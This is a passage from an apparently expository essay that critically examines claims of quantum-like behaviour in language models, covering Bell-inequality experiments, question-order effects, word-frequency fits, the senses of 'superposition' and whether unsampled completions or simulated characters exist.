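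Sienicki (2026) replies that the result shows strong dependence on context, not entanglement, because a prompt that contains the test's settings can change everything about how the model answers. A score of 4 is also higher than quantum theory allows, so it can't be a sign of stronger quantum entanglement. A closer equivalent of Bell's test would use isolated copies of the model, settings chosen at random from outside, repeated trials and estimates of uncertainty.

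*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that did isolate the copies. Four separate instances of a model each received a short persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver, and interpreted a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Across 32 models and many decoding settings, S was outside the classical range in 577 of 1,621 cases (35.6 per cent) and reached 4. The researchers say that using quantum mathematics doesn't require quantum processes in the model, but they conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to internal states could explain the answers, which would limit methods such as patching.

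That conclusion doesn't follow, because the limit of 2 holds for isolated instances. Each answer depends only on the instance's own prompt, the shared weights and its own random numbers. Apparent violations must therefore come from chance, the scoring or some unintended connection between the instances.

Chance could easily be enough if the four averages came from separate answers, since the researchers ran only ten trials per setting. Suppose the true averages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so that S is exactly 2. With ten trials for each average, the measured S would exceed 2 about 44 per cent of the time. If each trial instead used the same four answers for all four products, S for that trial would be

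a(b − b′) + a′(b + b′)

where each letter is +1 or −1. One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so every trial gives exactly 2 or −2, and no average of such trials can be outside that range. Any larger value would then have to come from the scoring. The scores of every model were most often close to 2, which is also what nearly deterministic answers would produce.

### Opinion polls and word counts

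Another supposed sign of quantum structure comes from opinion polls. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked about Al Gore first. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 per cent. A quantum model of judgment predicts that these two shares will be equal, and this holds approximately across 72 datasets.

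Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple classical rule also predicts the QQ equality. Suppose people repeat their first answer 20 per cent of the time and otherwise answer each question independently, saying yes to question A 50 per cent of the time and to question B 70 per cent. Asking B after A lowers B's share of yes answers from 70 to 66 per cent, but the two answers differ 40 per cent of the time in either order.

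Kang also ran a pilot test on Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model. Its answers to direct questions were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs, and no pair showed the kind of context dependence that would rule out a classical explanation. Kang mainly concludes that researchers should check that a model's answers vary enough before interpreting their distribution. Too little variation is likely after post-training, which often concentrates probability on a single answer.

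Aerts and colleagues also found quantum statistics in word counts. They had Gemini write a 2,861-word Winnie-the-Pooh story, ranked its words by frequency and treated each word's rank as an energy level. They then compared the word counts with two formulas from physics. The Bose–Einstein formula describes how indistinguishable particles such as photons spread over energy levels, and the Maxwell–Boltzmann formula does the same for classical particles. The Bose–Einstein formula fitted much better. The story's most common word, "a", appears 132 times, while the Bose–Einstein formula predicts 185 and the Maxwell–Boltzmann formula predicts 23.

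Sienicki points out that when rank stands in for energy, the Bose–Einstein curve can closely resemble Zipf's law over a wide range of ranks. Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The classical formula becomes an exponential decline, which fits word counts of this kind poorly. The Bose–Einstein curve's better fit therefore shows little more than that Gemini's story has ordinary word frequencies.

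### Other things called superposition

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, "superposition" has an unrelated meaning. It refers to a network storing more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two dimensions can hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once. The overlapping features needn't be alternatives, since a question in French can activate both a French feature and a question feature that share dimensions. This kind of superposition also involves no randomness.

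Researchers studying reasoning without written tokens use "superposition" in another sense, for vectors that combine several candidate tokens, as in the path-finding transformers of *Reasoning by Superposition*. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) cites several papers on this idea, including one whose title is a question about whether the superposition is an illusion.

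*Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) adds a quantum-inspired superposition to diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise instead of writing from left to right. The researchers combined a prompt about a forest with one about snow, and a final measurement selected one of them. On average, the resulting text was closer to the unselected prompt than text generated from a single prompt was, although the unselected prompt's influence could disappear early in the process. Ordinary sampling has no such step. When the draw is "Rain", the software adds only "Rain" to the text, whatever probability "Moon" had.

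### Completions that nobody samples

Suppose a model writes "Rain again" when it might have written "Moon under ice". One view is that the unsampled completion is only a disposition, a fact about what the model would do under other conditions. Similarly, a die that lands on two could have landed on five, and its shape explains the odds, but the roll of five that didn't happen doesn't exist anywhere.

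The best argument for this view is that the software never computes most possible completions. Once it draws "Rain", it does not run the network on "Moon", so it never calculates the probability of "under" after "Moon". The comparison with many worlds also fails here, because every branch happens in Everett's interpretation, while a language model produces only the branches that someone runs.

The reply is that the faces of a die play no part in any calculation before the roll, whereas a language model sometimes computes something about texts it doesn't write. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude and the probes for final answers support this. On this second view, some unsampled completions are alternatives that the model has partly computed.

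Defenders of the first view can answer that a network with a feature for "habit" has not computed most of the words in the line "His hunger was a powerful habit". This seems right for whole completions, but the die is still too simple a comparison, because it has no state that corresponds to considering a five. The couplet experiments suggest that models differ in how much of an alternative they compute.

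### Characters that nobody samples

The same question arises for simulated characters. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) says that all possible simulacra already exist in the model and that prompting favours some of them. Shanahan and colleagues instead hold that simulacra come into being only when the simulator runs. The disagreement is partly about words. A model that can write like a pirate has that ability in its weights even when it isn't using it, and people can choose whether to call the unused ability a simulacrum.

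A harder question is whether running the network is enough for a character to exist, or whether the software must also sample tokens. The best argument for requiring sampling is that a character is a pattern across many words. Until the text distinguishes a kind nurse from a cruel one, the same hidden states serve for both, and no particular nurse exists.

Against this view, suppose a chatbot writes a 500-word monologue by sampling, and someone pastes the same conversation into another copy of the model. The second copy computes the same hidden states as it reads the monologue, but samples none of the words. If sampling is essential for a character to exist, the character existed in the first run but not in the second. Both networks did the same calculations, so the difference would come from a random-number generator outside the network.

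A defender could reply that the draw changes what the calculations do. In the first run, they affect which words come next, but in the second, the words are already fixed.

The alternative is that a character exists whenever the network works out what that character would say or do, whether or not a sample is then drawn. Existence then depends on the computation, not on an external number. It is hard to decide how much computation is enough. Estimating that a pirate may speak next takes far less than working out his reply, and a network might do some of this work for several characters at once. The two views can give very different counts of characters, which matters to anyone who thinks simulated characters could have interests.

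Rewinding makes it even harder to count characters. A user who regenerates a reply ten times has ten continuations of one conversation, which could contain ten characters or one character with ten possible futures. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) imagines meeting an embodied agent whose existence is spread over many branches like this. People would keep reshaping the distribution of roles that makes up its identity, if "identity" is the right word, by returning to earlier points in its life.

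Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein to argue that there is no hidden fact about whether such a being is conscious. People would learn how it behaves and how it works, and might then settle on new words to describe it. The strength of this position is that it requires no facts beyond those that observation could reveal. Critics can object that whether something suffers shouldn't depend on how a community decides to talk. Shanahan acknowledges a related worry about moral relativism, and answers that his approach doesn't require anyone to accept a community's decision to put chatbots before people.
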